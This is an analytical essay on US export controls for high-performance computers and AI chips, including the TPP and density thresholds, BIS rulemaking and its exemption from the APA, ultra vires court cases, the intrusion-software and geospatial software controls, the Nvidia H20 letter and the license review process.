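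Scientists at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use powerful computers to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce told GAO that this information played no part in the 1995 decision. An Energy Department study finished in June 1998 concluded that China's nuclear program had the most to gain from powerful computers, especially under a ban on nuclear testing. A country just starting a nuclear weapons program could design a simple bomb on a personal computer.

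William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, gave the department's fullest reply at a hearing published in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He thought foreign availability now mattered less than controllability. American companies were selling thousands of these machines in Europe and Asia, the second-hand market was active, and many countries had no reexport controls of their own. He believed nobody could realistically stop a well-funded weapons program from getting computers much below 10,000 MTOPS. He also thought this did not matter a great deal, because American engineers had built the tanks, aircraft and missiles then in service with computers of less than 1,000 MTOPS, and because good test data and experience in building weapons were more important.

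GAO had looked for foreign competitors and found only three Japanese companies, a German one, and a British one that had never sold outside the European Union. All three governments had their own export controls, so tier 3 buyers could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers. This doesn't refute Reinsch, since a computer with no foreign rival can still reach those buyers through resale. But neither Commerce nor the Stanford study had measured how many computers did.

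The increases of 2000 were based on forecasts. Commerce expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so the president set the threshold at 28,000. The law required his report to cover all potential military uses. GAO counted 22 uses in his August report, although the 1998 Stanford study had listed 172 that ran at or below the new level. The report also didn't connect any of the 22 to a specific effect on US security. Commerce and Defense largely accepted these findings but rejected the proposal for a panel of experts. They said officials were already reviewing the question, but gave no evidence of the review when asked.

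In 2002 the president's report justified raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS by wrongly predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. The report named ten companies, but GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making such a server. GAO also found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The new threshold was far above the 28,000 MTOPS that other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still used. Commerce said it had done a thorough review that included a market analysis and advice from the other departments. But the president's report did not contain the market analysis, and Commerce did not supply it when asked.

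The two sides were partly addressing different questions. The question under the 1997 Act was what foreign militaries could do with faster computers, which concerns the first two premises. The agencies responded on the third, arguing that nobody could control the computers anyway. Under the Stanford framework, that answer is enough if true, because a threshold below the lower bound fails however dangerous the applications are. In 2002, though, the agencies took the lower bound from an industry forecast without checking it.

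### Clusters and the change to Weighted TeraFLOPS

The State Department conceded that the 2002 report had gaps but thought they made no difference, because buyers could get the same performance by clustering. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that divides a problem among them. A buyer can assemble one from machines that each fall below the threshold. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, well above the license threshold even after the increases of 2000. An Indian institute on Commerce's Entity List advertised that it had designed a cluster.

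Experts disagreed about how much clusters mattered. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote in 2000 that ignoring them created "a false sense of security." But officials at Los Alamos told GAO that a cluster is harder to run than to build, because operators must schedule jobs and move data without the software a supercomputer's maker would supply. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. If so, a threshold on single machines still limited a foreign laboratory's computing, though less than it would have without clusters.

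MTOPS had other faults. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. A group of government, industry and academic experts found in December 1997 that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Three reports in 2000 and 2001, from GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, recommended dropping MTOPS. CSIS thought no other single measure would do better.

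The replacement came through Wassenaar, whose members adopted a new formula in December 2005. The president applied it in February 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulation relies on:

**APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ**

R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT). Specialized supercomputers are easier to control than commodity machines, so the weights give them three times the score for the same raw speed. The new threshold for tier 3 was 0.75 WT, which a computer with ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second.

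GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) raised the old complaints again about the new threshold. Officials had kept no record of why they chose 0.75 over the alternatives. They had relied partly on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on reports from their owners. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions on their use, and all but one of these could now go to China, India or Russia without a license or conditions. Commerce replied that Defense's test results agreed with the ranking. Defense said that nobody could list every military use of computers that become obsolete in three to six years. That is a fair objection to the law, but the administration had not asked Congress to change it.

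The new formula distinguished specialized supercomputers from mass-market machines better than MTOPS had, but buyers could still assemble a cluster from uncontrolled parts.

### The October 2022 limits on AI chips

A measure based on 64-bit arithmetic is a poor guide to AI performance. Neural networks can be trained using much shorter numbers, and chip designers have optimized for them. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but fewer than 20 trillion at 64 bits.

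On October 7, 2022, BIS created a new entry, 3A090, for chips that met two tests. For the first, an exporter multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. A chip met the test if the result reached 4,800. A chip can usually process twice as many numbers when they are half as long, so multiplying by length keeps the score from depending on which format the maker advertises. The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations or 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a score of 4,992.

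The second test was how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow links waste much of their computing power. Around 2000, experts had suggested restricting connections between computers as an answer to clustering. The 2022 rule also covered whole clusters by requiring a license for items destined for a Chinese supercomputer that could perform more than 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet.

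The A100 only just met both tests. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, so it failed the second test and needed no license. Nvidia soon did the same with its next model, selling the H800 in place of the H100.

### TPP and performance density

BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and gave the arithmetic score a formal name, total processing performance:

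**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because makers' data sheets count each step as two operations. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. BIS also added a second measure:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters**

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only silicon made with advanced manufacturing processes counts toward the area.

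The A800 shows how the rule changed. It performs 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Dividing that by its die area of 826 square millimeters gives a density of 6.04. In 2022 its score was over the limit, but its links were too slow for the entry to apply. Since 2023 its TPP alone has been enough to require a license.

The density threshold keeps chipmakers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the A800 in half and sold the halves separately, each would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, and a buyer could use twice as many. But each half would still have a density of 6.04, and the rule covers any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive.

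Total processing performance (TPP) is still the measure in late 2026, and a later limit on data centers also uses it, at 12 million TPP. The 2023 entry has an upper and a lower band.

| Band | A chip falls in it if it has |
|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

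Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has a TPP of about 5,300 and lost the exemption, so Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China. For chips in the lower band, an exporter can use a license exception after giving BIS 25 days' notice, much like the ten-day notice Congress created for computers in 1997.

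Nvidia designed another data-center chip, the H20, around these numbers. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, so it falls just outside the lower band. It also has faster memory than the original H100, which makes it good at running trained models. TPP, like MTOPS, leaves memory out. In April 2025 BIS closed this gap with a letter to Nvidia that required a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. BIS had already added high-bandwidth memory itself to the list in December 2024. That entry covers stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

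In January 2026 BIS added another threshold, which determines how it reviews applications to sell listed chips to China. It used to presume denial, but it now reviews an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets other conditions. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is below both limits, although its TPP is more than three times the level at which a chip needs a license. The newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, exceeds both limits.

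## Issuing the control by rule or by letter

BIS set its 2022 and 2023 chip thresholds in published rules that bind every exporter, but it controlled Nvidia's H20 chip with a private letter to the company. Officials can choose among several such instruments, and their choice affects how soon a control starts, who learns of it, and whether anyone outside the government can point out a mistake before companies have to comply.

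### From draft to Federal Register

A new control usually starts with engineers and regulatory staff at BIS, who have to turn a concern about a technology into an entry that exporters can check their products against. Technical advisory committees of industry specialists and government officials advise them. Such advisers told Commerce in 1999 how much computing power buyers could get by clustering ordinary machines. The industry members often know the products better than the officials do, but many work for companies that would have to obey the control.

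The draft then goes to other departments, mainly State, Defense and Energy. If the control carries out an international agreement, governments have already agreed on how to describe the item, so the departments discuss which destinations need a license, which exceptions apply and how strictly to judge applications. This can take more than a year. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain hacking tools in December 2013, but BIS did not publish a proposal until May 2015.

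The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, then reviews the draft rule if the government classes it as "significant", and asks about its costs and benefits. The 2015 proposal on hacking tools was classed as significant, but a 2020 control on image-analysis software was not. A draft can stall at this stage. According to the National Law Review, BIS sent OIRA a draft of a new AI rule in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

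Under ECRA's *Administrative procedure* section in the U.S. Code, the president must also tell one Senate and one House committee in advance about any proposed change to the EAR and explain the reasons for it. This requirement does not let the committees veto the change. BIS then publishes the rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with an explanatory preamble and an effective date.

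BIS does all this with about 500 employees, and several of its most experienced officials left in 2025. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, the trade lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) observed that BIS was issuing fewer rules, that the new ones were shorter and less technical, and that its staff talked less with industry. They warned that simpler rules may cover far more transactions. A short entry is easier to write than one with the density thresholds of 2023, but it separates dangerous products from harmless ones less well.

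### The exemption from ordinary procedure

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) when they make a rule. They publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or contrary to law.

ECRA exempts officials' work under it from the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The two exceptions concern penalties, so a company that BIS wants to fine can still get a formal hearing.

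The exemption goes back to the Export Control Act of 1949. Congress gave two reasons for it, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. The law was meant to be a temporary extension of wartime measures, and it was closely connected with foreign policy and national security. Export controls stopped being temporary long ago, so the first reason no longer applies.

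The 1979 Act kept the exemption, but in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress stated its intent that BIS's predecessor issue controls as proposals "to the extent practicable." If a control had to take effect immediately, officials should still let the public comment and reissue the rule after considering the comments. ECRA's section on administrative procedure contains no such statement. ECRA's emerging-technology clause requires public comment, but officials can issue most other controls without it.

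The exemption lapsed with the 1979 Act in 2001, so BIS's 2015 proposal relied on a different exception, which the APA makes for military and foreign affairs functions. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that this exception covers all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across the border. The declaration matters more for other areas of trade. A former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected little immediate effect on export rules, since ECRA already had its own exemption.

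### What a court can still review

A company can still sue if BIS does something the statute plainly forbids. Lawyers call this *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") review.

The leading export case is *Dart v. United States* (1988), which Cordell described for the National Academies in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*. Commerce had accused Dart, an exporter of equipment for making electronics, of shipping restricted machinery to Czechoslovakia without a license. After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge dismissed the charges because Commerce had not shown that Dart knew, or should have known, that the shipment needed a license. An assistant secretary reversed the judge, fined Dart $150,000 and barred it from exporting for 15 years. The statute made the decision final and barred courts from reviewing it. But it allowed the official only to "affirm, modify,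 or vacate" the judge's ruling, and the appeals court held that a reversal was none of these.

Dart's victory was narrow. A court that finds an action *ultra vires* sends the case back to the agency, which can reach the same result again by lawful means. A challenger cannot bring such a case merely because it disagrees with the agency about the facts or the meaning of the law.

The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard these cases are to win. Commerce had put Changji, which operated a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labor, which the company denied. Changji had a respectable textual argument. ECRA requires Commerce to list foreign parties that threaten the United States under a paragraph covering weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different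 paragraph, about foreign policy in general.

The court rejected this argument because ECRA also lets Commerce take any other lawful action needed to carry out the statute. Nothing in ECRA forbade listing a company for human rights abuses, so Commerce had not crossed a "clear and mandatory" limit. The judges also deferred to the government on foreign affairs and national security. They considered this kind of lawsuit a long shot, comparing it to "a Hail Mary pass" in football.

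Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules could ever count as *ultra vires*. If the court is right, the procedures that BIS writes for itself give companies little protection in court.

The court ruled early in the case, when the company was asking for a temporary order, but the legal standard applies well beyond the Entity List. The gap between export controls and other regulation has since grown, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in ordinary APA cases. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, which have mattered most for people who publish software.

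### Arguments over the exemption

In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that Congress repeal the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), as had a National Academies panel. ACUS argued that much of Commerce's export work resembles that of other licensing agencies and would benefit from public comment as theirs does. The APA already lets agencies skip public comment for military and foreign affairs functions, and it bars judicial review of decisions that a statute leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. Other trade and export control laws had worked within those limits. Without the threat of judicial review, Commerce had little incentive to explain its decisions. The law required it to give reasons when it denied a license, but ACUS found that the reasons were often minimal and uninformative.

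Cordell added that Commerce had sometimes departed from what Congress intended. One of his examples was the dispute over wire bonders, chipmaking machines that stayed under export control after the president had approved their release. He thought the prospect of a lawsuit would encourage officials to write clearer rules and keep better records. He answered the objection that exporters would flood the courts by saying that lawsuits are expensive and that judges already turn away people who have not first used the agency's own appeals.

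The best argument for the exemption is the need for speed and secrecy. During a 60-day comment period, foreign buyers can learn what the government is about to restrict and have two months to order it. Officials may also rely on intelligence that they cannot publish, and judges are poorly placed to decide how dangerous a foreign laboratory is. But courts usually defer on such questions already, and ACUS wanted to preserve that deference. It proposed sending all appeals to a single court, the Federal Circuit, which could build expertise, and letting companies' lawyers see classified evidence under protective orders where possible.

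These arguments justify skipping the comment stage for urgent controls better than for all controls. One practical advantage of a blanket exemption is that BIS never has to defend a rule's urgency in court. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that would have allowed limited review of licensing decisions, but the president vetoed it. Since 1991 Congress has sided with the executive branch, and it kept the exemption in 2018. The old complaints continue, with Moloney (2025) arguing that Entity List decisions lack transparency and take too long, and that BIS and its partner agencies should give listed companies a factual explanation.

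Since the law rarely requires a particular procedure, BIS has a wide choice of instruments.

| Instrument | When it takes effect | Who can see it | Whom it binds | How a mistake gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Not until BIS issues a later rule | Everyone, before it applies | Nobody yet | BIS changes or drops the text |
| Temporary classification | On publication | Everyone | Anyone exporting the item | It expires after a year unless BIS renews it |
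| Interim final rule | At once or on a set date | Everyone, often only as it takes effect | Anyone exporting the item or dealing with the parties covered | BIS issues another rule |
| "Is informed" letter | When the company receives notice | The company, unless someone discloses it | The company | BIS sends another letter or grants licenses |

These categories can overlap. BIS issued its 2020 temporary classification of image-analysis software in the form of an interim final rule.

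### The intrusion-software proposal

In 2013, Wassenaar's members agreed to control hacking tools, mainly products for spying on people. European companies had been selling governments software that secretly took over phones and computers, and some of those governments used it against journalists and dissidents. The members wanted such sales to require an export license.

They defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or alters a program's normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. The new entries covered the systems and programs that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A person whose phone was infected could therefore travel abroad without exporting a controlled item.

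The definition caused trouble because it described a technique that defenders also use. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often has to prove that it is serious by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program run outside instructions. Companies also pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weak points, which is called penetration testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) that the entries would cover penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and that controlled technology would include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

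Suppose a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's software. Emailing the company an explanation of how to exploit it could have been an export that needed a license. Discussing it with an Indian colleague in the next office could have been a deemed export. Because the EAR do not cover published information, the researcher could have taken less legal risk by posting the flaw online, where criminals would see it, than by warning the company privately.

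The licensing terms BIS proposed made the problem worse. Exporters would have needed a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no license exceptions, and might have had to hand over source code on request. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to items with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the manufacturer has not yet fixed. These are the flaws researchers most need to report. BIS planned to soften the effect by granting broad licenses to certain kinds of customers, and it noted that it already controlled many of the products because they contained encryption.

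To its credit, BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have. So it issued a proposal, although the law did not require one, and asked companies how many more licenses they would need, how many of those would be for deemed exports, and whether the rule would interfere with legitimate research.

BIS received nearly 300 comments, which were overwhelmingly negative. Google said it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licenses. Security firms with staff in several countries pointed out that an attack can spread in hours, while a license takes weeks. ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* lists among the proposal's effects the growth in controlled items, the extra information required from applicants and the loss of license exceptions.

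The comments also showed that BIS could not solve the problem alone. It could add license exceptions, but Wassenaar had set the definition, and its 41 members changed their lists only by consensus. The European Union had already adopted the 2013 wording in October 2014. The Export Law Blog (2015) had speculated that BIS was taking so long because it was struggling with an overbroad definition, but the proposal used that definition.

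In 2016 the United States decided to reopen the agreement. It brought security researchers into its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up programs that pay people to report flaws. The members agreed on the main changes in December 2017. They excluded technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the part about software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, so that it covered only "command and control," the function an attacker uses to direct infected machines. Ordinary software updates were exempted.

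BIS took almost four more years to write the American rule, which appeared in the Federal Register as an interim final rule in October 2021 (*Information Security Controls*, 2021). The rule kept license requirements on the tools but created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that permits many exports without an application. The exception's main limits apply to embargoed countries and to government customers in countries that raise security concerns.

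DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) noted that ACE can cover most countries but depends so heavily on the facts of each transaction that it is useful only for a narrow set of exports. Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware* called the new rule a mix of good and bad news for security professionals, who would still face compliance costs. BIS delayed the rule's effective date from January 19 to March 7, 2022, and said it might modify the text, according to International Trade Insights (2022). That May it issued a final version with small corrections and clarifications.

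More than eight years passed between the agreement and a working American control, a serious delay for anyone worried about spyware. But because BIS had issued the 2015 text as a proposal, no American researcher ever had to comply with it. If BIS had put it into effect immediately, companies would have had to seek licenses for routine defensive work while governments spent two and a half years renegotiating the definition.

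### The geospatial-software classification

BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012 for items that seem to need a control but match no existing entry. The Y stands for a letter from A to E, and software is classified as 0D521. Commerce can add an item if Defense and State agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. The classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. After that, BIS can extend it only if the under secretary in charge of the bureau decides that doing so is in the national interest. An item whose classification runs out becomes EAR99.

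On January 6, 2020, BIS used the series to control software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, and point clouds, which are sets of points that map a surface in three dimensions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) limited the control to programs with all four of these features:

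1. The program has "a graphical user interface that enables the user to identify objects", such as vehicles or houses, and collect examples of what the object does and does not look like.
2. It adjusts the scale, color and rotation of the positive examples to make them more alike.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used for images, to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in new imagery by "matching the rotational pattern" from the examples.

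The entry reads like the specification of a single product. BIS's instructions for the series allow an entry to identify an item by its model number or by a broader description, and this description was only slightly broader than a model number. It did not cover the general methods that universities had worried about in 2018, when BIS asked about controlling "computer vision" as a whole. The entry was also easy to avoid. A program operated by typed commands lacks the graphical interface required by the first criterion, so it falls outside the entry even if it is equally good at finding missile launchers.

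Exporters of software that did match needed a license for every country except Canada, and the only license exception covered the US government. BIS took comments until March 6, 2020.

The United States submitted its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore extended the control in its *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Wassenaar's deliberations in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter, and BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control again, to January 6, 2023, with the same four criteria as the first notice.

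The control appears to have ended on January 6, 2023. Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave that as the date on which the software would become EAR99 and recorded no later renewal. The same table still contained an epoxy for hiding electronic components from X-rays, with an end date of November 2016. These controls expire on their listed dates without being repealed, so exporters have to notice the dates themselves.

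Delay in a foreign availability assessment kept a control in place, whereas a temporary classification expires unless officials act. Automatic expiry suits a fast-moving field, but it also means that a control can lapse, whatever its merits, because an international meeting did not take place.

### Interim final rules

An interim final rule is legally binding from its effective date, while BIS continues to collect comments. BIS said in 2020 that it chose this form for the geospatial control because national security required immediate action but it still wanted the public's views on a new item. It had used the same method in December 1996 to transfer encryption software to its own list, and has done so for most of the major chip controls since 2022.

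Once an interim rule is in force, companies have already changed their products and contracts to comply with it, and officials are no longer deciding whether to issue it. BIS also has no general deadline for replacing it with a final rule. Because of these weaknesses, it matters how often comments lead to changes in the rule.

The record in four recent cases is mixed. The geospatial criteria stayed the same through both renewals. Comments on the 2021 cybersecurity rule led to modest clarifications, although that rule had already benefited from the much larger response to the 2015 proposal. BIS answered comments on the October 2022 chip rule a year later, in the rule that introduced performance density and tightened the limits. That rule was also an interim final rule, so the public was again commenting on a text already due to take effect.

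In the fourth case, the text changed quickly, but not because of comments. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign affiliate in which they owned 50% or more. According to Timura and Toussaint, this "affiliates rule" took effect on one day's notice and brought tens of thousands of additional companies under control. Exporters had to investigate who owned their customers, which was especially hard for small firms. That November, after trade talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a bargain with China. The suspension relieved exporters but did not settle whether the rule was well designed.

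The four cases give no evidence that comments on an interim final rule often lead BIS to withdraw or loosen a major control. Comments had far more effect on the 2015 proposal, which BIS had not yet committed to. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, however, and BIS may also change a draft in response to industry before it publishes anything.

BIS can issue even a final rule without taking public comment, as it did in January 2026 with the rule on selling H200-class chips to China. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule from that January, instead of issuing a rule to rescind it. GAO concluded a year later that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

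### The H20 letter

With an "is informed" letter, BIS can require a company to get a license without changing the published regulations. Several parts of the EAR restrict exports for dangerous end uses, such as weapons programs and certain supercomputers, and they let BIS notify a company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of being put to such a use. The company then needs a license, even for an item that wouldn't otherwise require one. BIS can give the notice orally, as long as it follows up in writing.

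On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters or parent companies in any of those countries. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The H20 fell just outside the 2023 thresholds, so to control it through the list, BIS would have had to draft a new limit on memory or link speed and clear it with other departments.

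The public learned of this requirement because Nvidia, as a publicly traded company, disclosed it in a filing with the securities regulator (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia also reported the government's reason, which was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A privately owned company might not have disclosed either.

A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS has to send each competitor its own letter or change the regulations. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the Commerce Department had confirmed it was also restricting AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. But a manufacturer without a letter could not look up the exact terms in the Federal Register.

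Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 chips it had already made or ordered parts for. The charge for the quarter ending April 27 was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials (NVIDIA, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. A proposed rule would have given Nvidia time to reduce its stock, but it would also have given Chinese customers time to buy more of the chips that the government wanted to keep from them.

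The government reversed itself in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licenses for the H20. The National Law Review found no public document behind the change. Officials discussed their reasons in interviews, including a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets, but BIS never published an explanation of why a supercomputer risk that justified a license requirement in April had become acceptable three months later. The letter was therefore easy to reverse, but outsiders could not check which decision had been the mistake.

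BIS acted similarly on chip-design software. In late May 2025 it sent letters telling Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licenses for sales to China, and it withdrew the requirement in early July.

BIS has also used letters as a first step toward a rule. In August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia and AMD about their most powerful AI chips, and six weeks later the October rule applied similar limits to everyone. The letters stopped exports of the chips while officials finished a rule that other companies could read and comment on. No such rule followed the H20 letter, and in June 2026 Commerce again relied on letters alone when it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models.

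## Deciding license applications

When a rule or a letter requires a license, the exporter must apply to BIS, and other departments can object. Executive Order 12981, which Bill Clinton signed in December 1995, still governs how they reach a decision and gives them 90 days to do so. In early 2026, more than half of the technology firms in one survey reported average waits of more than 180 days.

### From filing to decision

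An exporter has to know which entry on the Commerce Control List describes its item. It can work this out itself or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. In fiscal year 2023, BIS answered 3,700 such requests and took an average of 201 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. That was about five times the average of 38 days for license applications.

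Clinton's order, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), sets a deadline for each step after BIS registers an application. The dates below are for an application that BIS registers on March 1 and the departments never agree on.

| Latest date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | 9 | BIS checks the classification and refers the application to Defense, State and Energy |
| April 9 | 39 | Each department recommends approval or denial |
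| April 23 | 53 | The chair of the Operating Committee, a group of officials from the four departments, decides |
| April 28 | 58 | A department that disagrees appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy |
| May 9 | 69 | That committee, made up of assistant secretaries, decides by majority vote |
| May 14 | 74 | The head of a dissenting department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board |
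| May 25 | 85 | The Board, made up of cabinet secretaries, decides by majority vote |
| May 30 | 90 | The head of a dissenting department appeals to the president |

The president has no deadline. The clock also stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials check that a foreign buyer is genuine, and while a foreign government considers giving assurances about how the buyer will use the item. A review can therefore last longer than 90 days without violating the order.

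Most applications never get past the second step. Of almost 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614, and 45 of those went on to the assistant secretaries. BIS can decide some applications within nine days, because the other departments may tell it which kinds they don't need to see. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department doesn't respond within 30 days, the order treats it as having no objection. An official in a Senate-confirmed post has to sign the first appeal.

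Commerce appoints the Operating Committee's chair, who hears the other departments but decides alone. Clinton made an exception for commercial satellites and certain jet-engine technology when he moved them from State's list to Commerce's. The committee decides those applications by majority vote, according to a Clinton message archived by the American Presidency Project.

The 90-day limit has less legal force than BIS and many of its critics suggest when they call it statutory. In ECRA, Congress only expressed its "sense" that licensing should be consistent with the 1995 order. The order gives companies no right to sue, so an exporter whose application is a year late can do little except ask about it.

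### Review policies, conditions and validated end users

The EAR specify how favorably reviewers should treat an application. Under a presumption of approval, reviewers grant the license unless they find a specific reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its case deserves an exception. In a case-by-case review, reviewers weigh the item, the buyer and the use without presuming approval or denial.

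Even companies on the Entity List can receive American goods under license. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided applications worth nearly $560 billion that involved listed Chinese companies, and it approved applications worth $222 billion (BIS, 2024). These sums cover what exporters asked permission to sell, which can be far more than they sell. All US exports under BIS licenses in fiscal year 2023 came to $8.5 billion.

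Approvals for listed companies have since almost stopped. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 16 new licenses from April to December 2025, all for unusual situations such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country. It contrasts them with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, mostly for the chipmaker SMIC and the telecommunications company Huawei, and calls the earlier practice "rubber-stamping." That description is hard to reconcile with BIS turning away about 60% of the applications by value in 2021. The count of 16 is also hard to interpret without the number of applications that BIS refused or left undecided.

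Reviewers can also approve a sale with conditions, such as limits on who may use the item. This lets them accept a sale they would otherwise oppose, as long as someone enforces the conditions.

BIS has replaced individual licenses with a standing approval for some regular customers, which it calls validated end users. Officials examine a foreign company's business and compliance plans once, and American exporters can then ship specified items to its approved sites. The program began in 2007 and covers only China and India. By September 2023 it included 11 companies in China and one in India, and exporters had used it for about 3,300 shipments worth $686 million.

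In September 2025 BIS published a rule revoking authorizations that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China receive chipmaking equipment without licenses, which it regarded as a loophole. Those factories' suppliers now need licenses, and BIS limits the factories' capacity and level of technology. A standing approval saves a great deal of paperwork, but a company that builds a factory that depends on one risks losing it if the policy changes.

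### What Commerce and Defense disagree about

Defense and Commerce were already quarreling over licenses in the 1980s. In 1985 Ronald Reagan let the Defense Department review some exports to non-communist countries, because buyers there could pass goods on to the Soviet bloc. Defense thought Commerce, which also promotes exports, gave too little weight to that risk, while Commerce thought Defense did the same with delays, lost sales and foreign competitors. The same disagreement slowed the foreign availability assessments.

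The 1995 order was a compromise that gave Defense, State and Energy the right to review any application but kept Commerce as chair at every level below the president.

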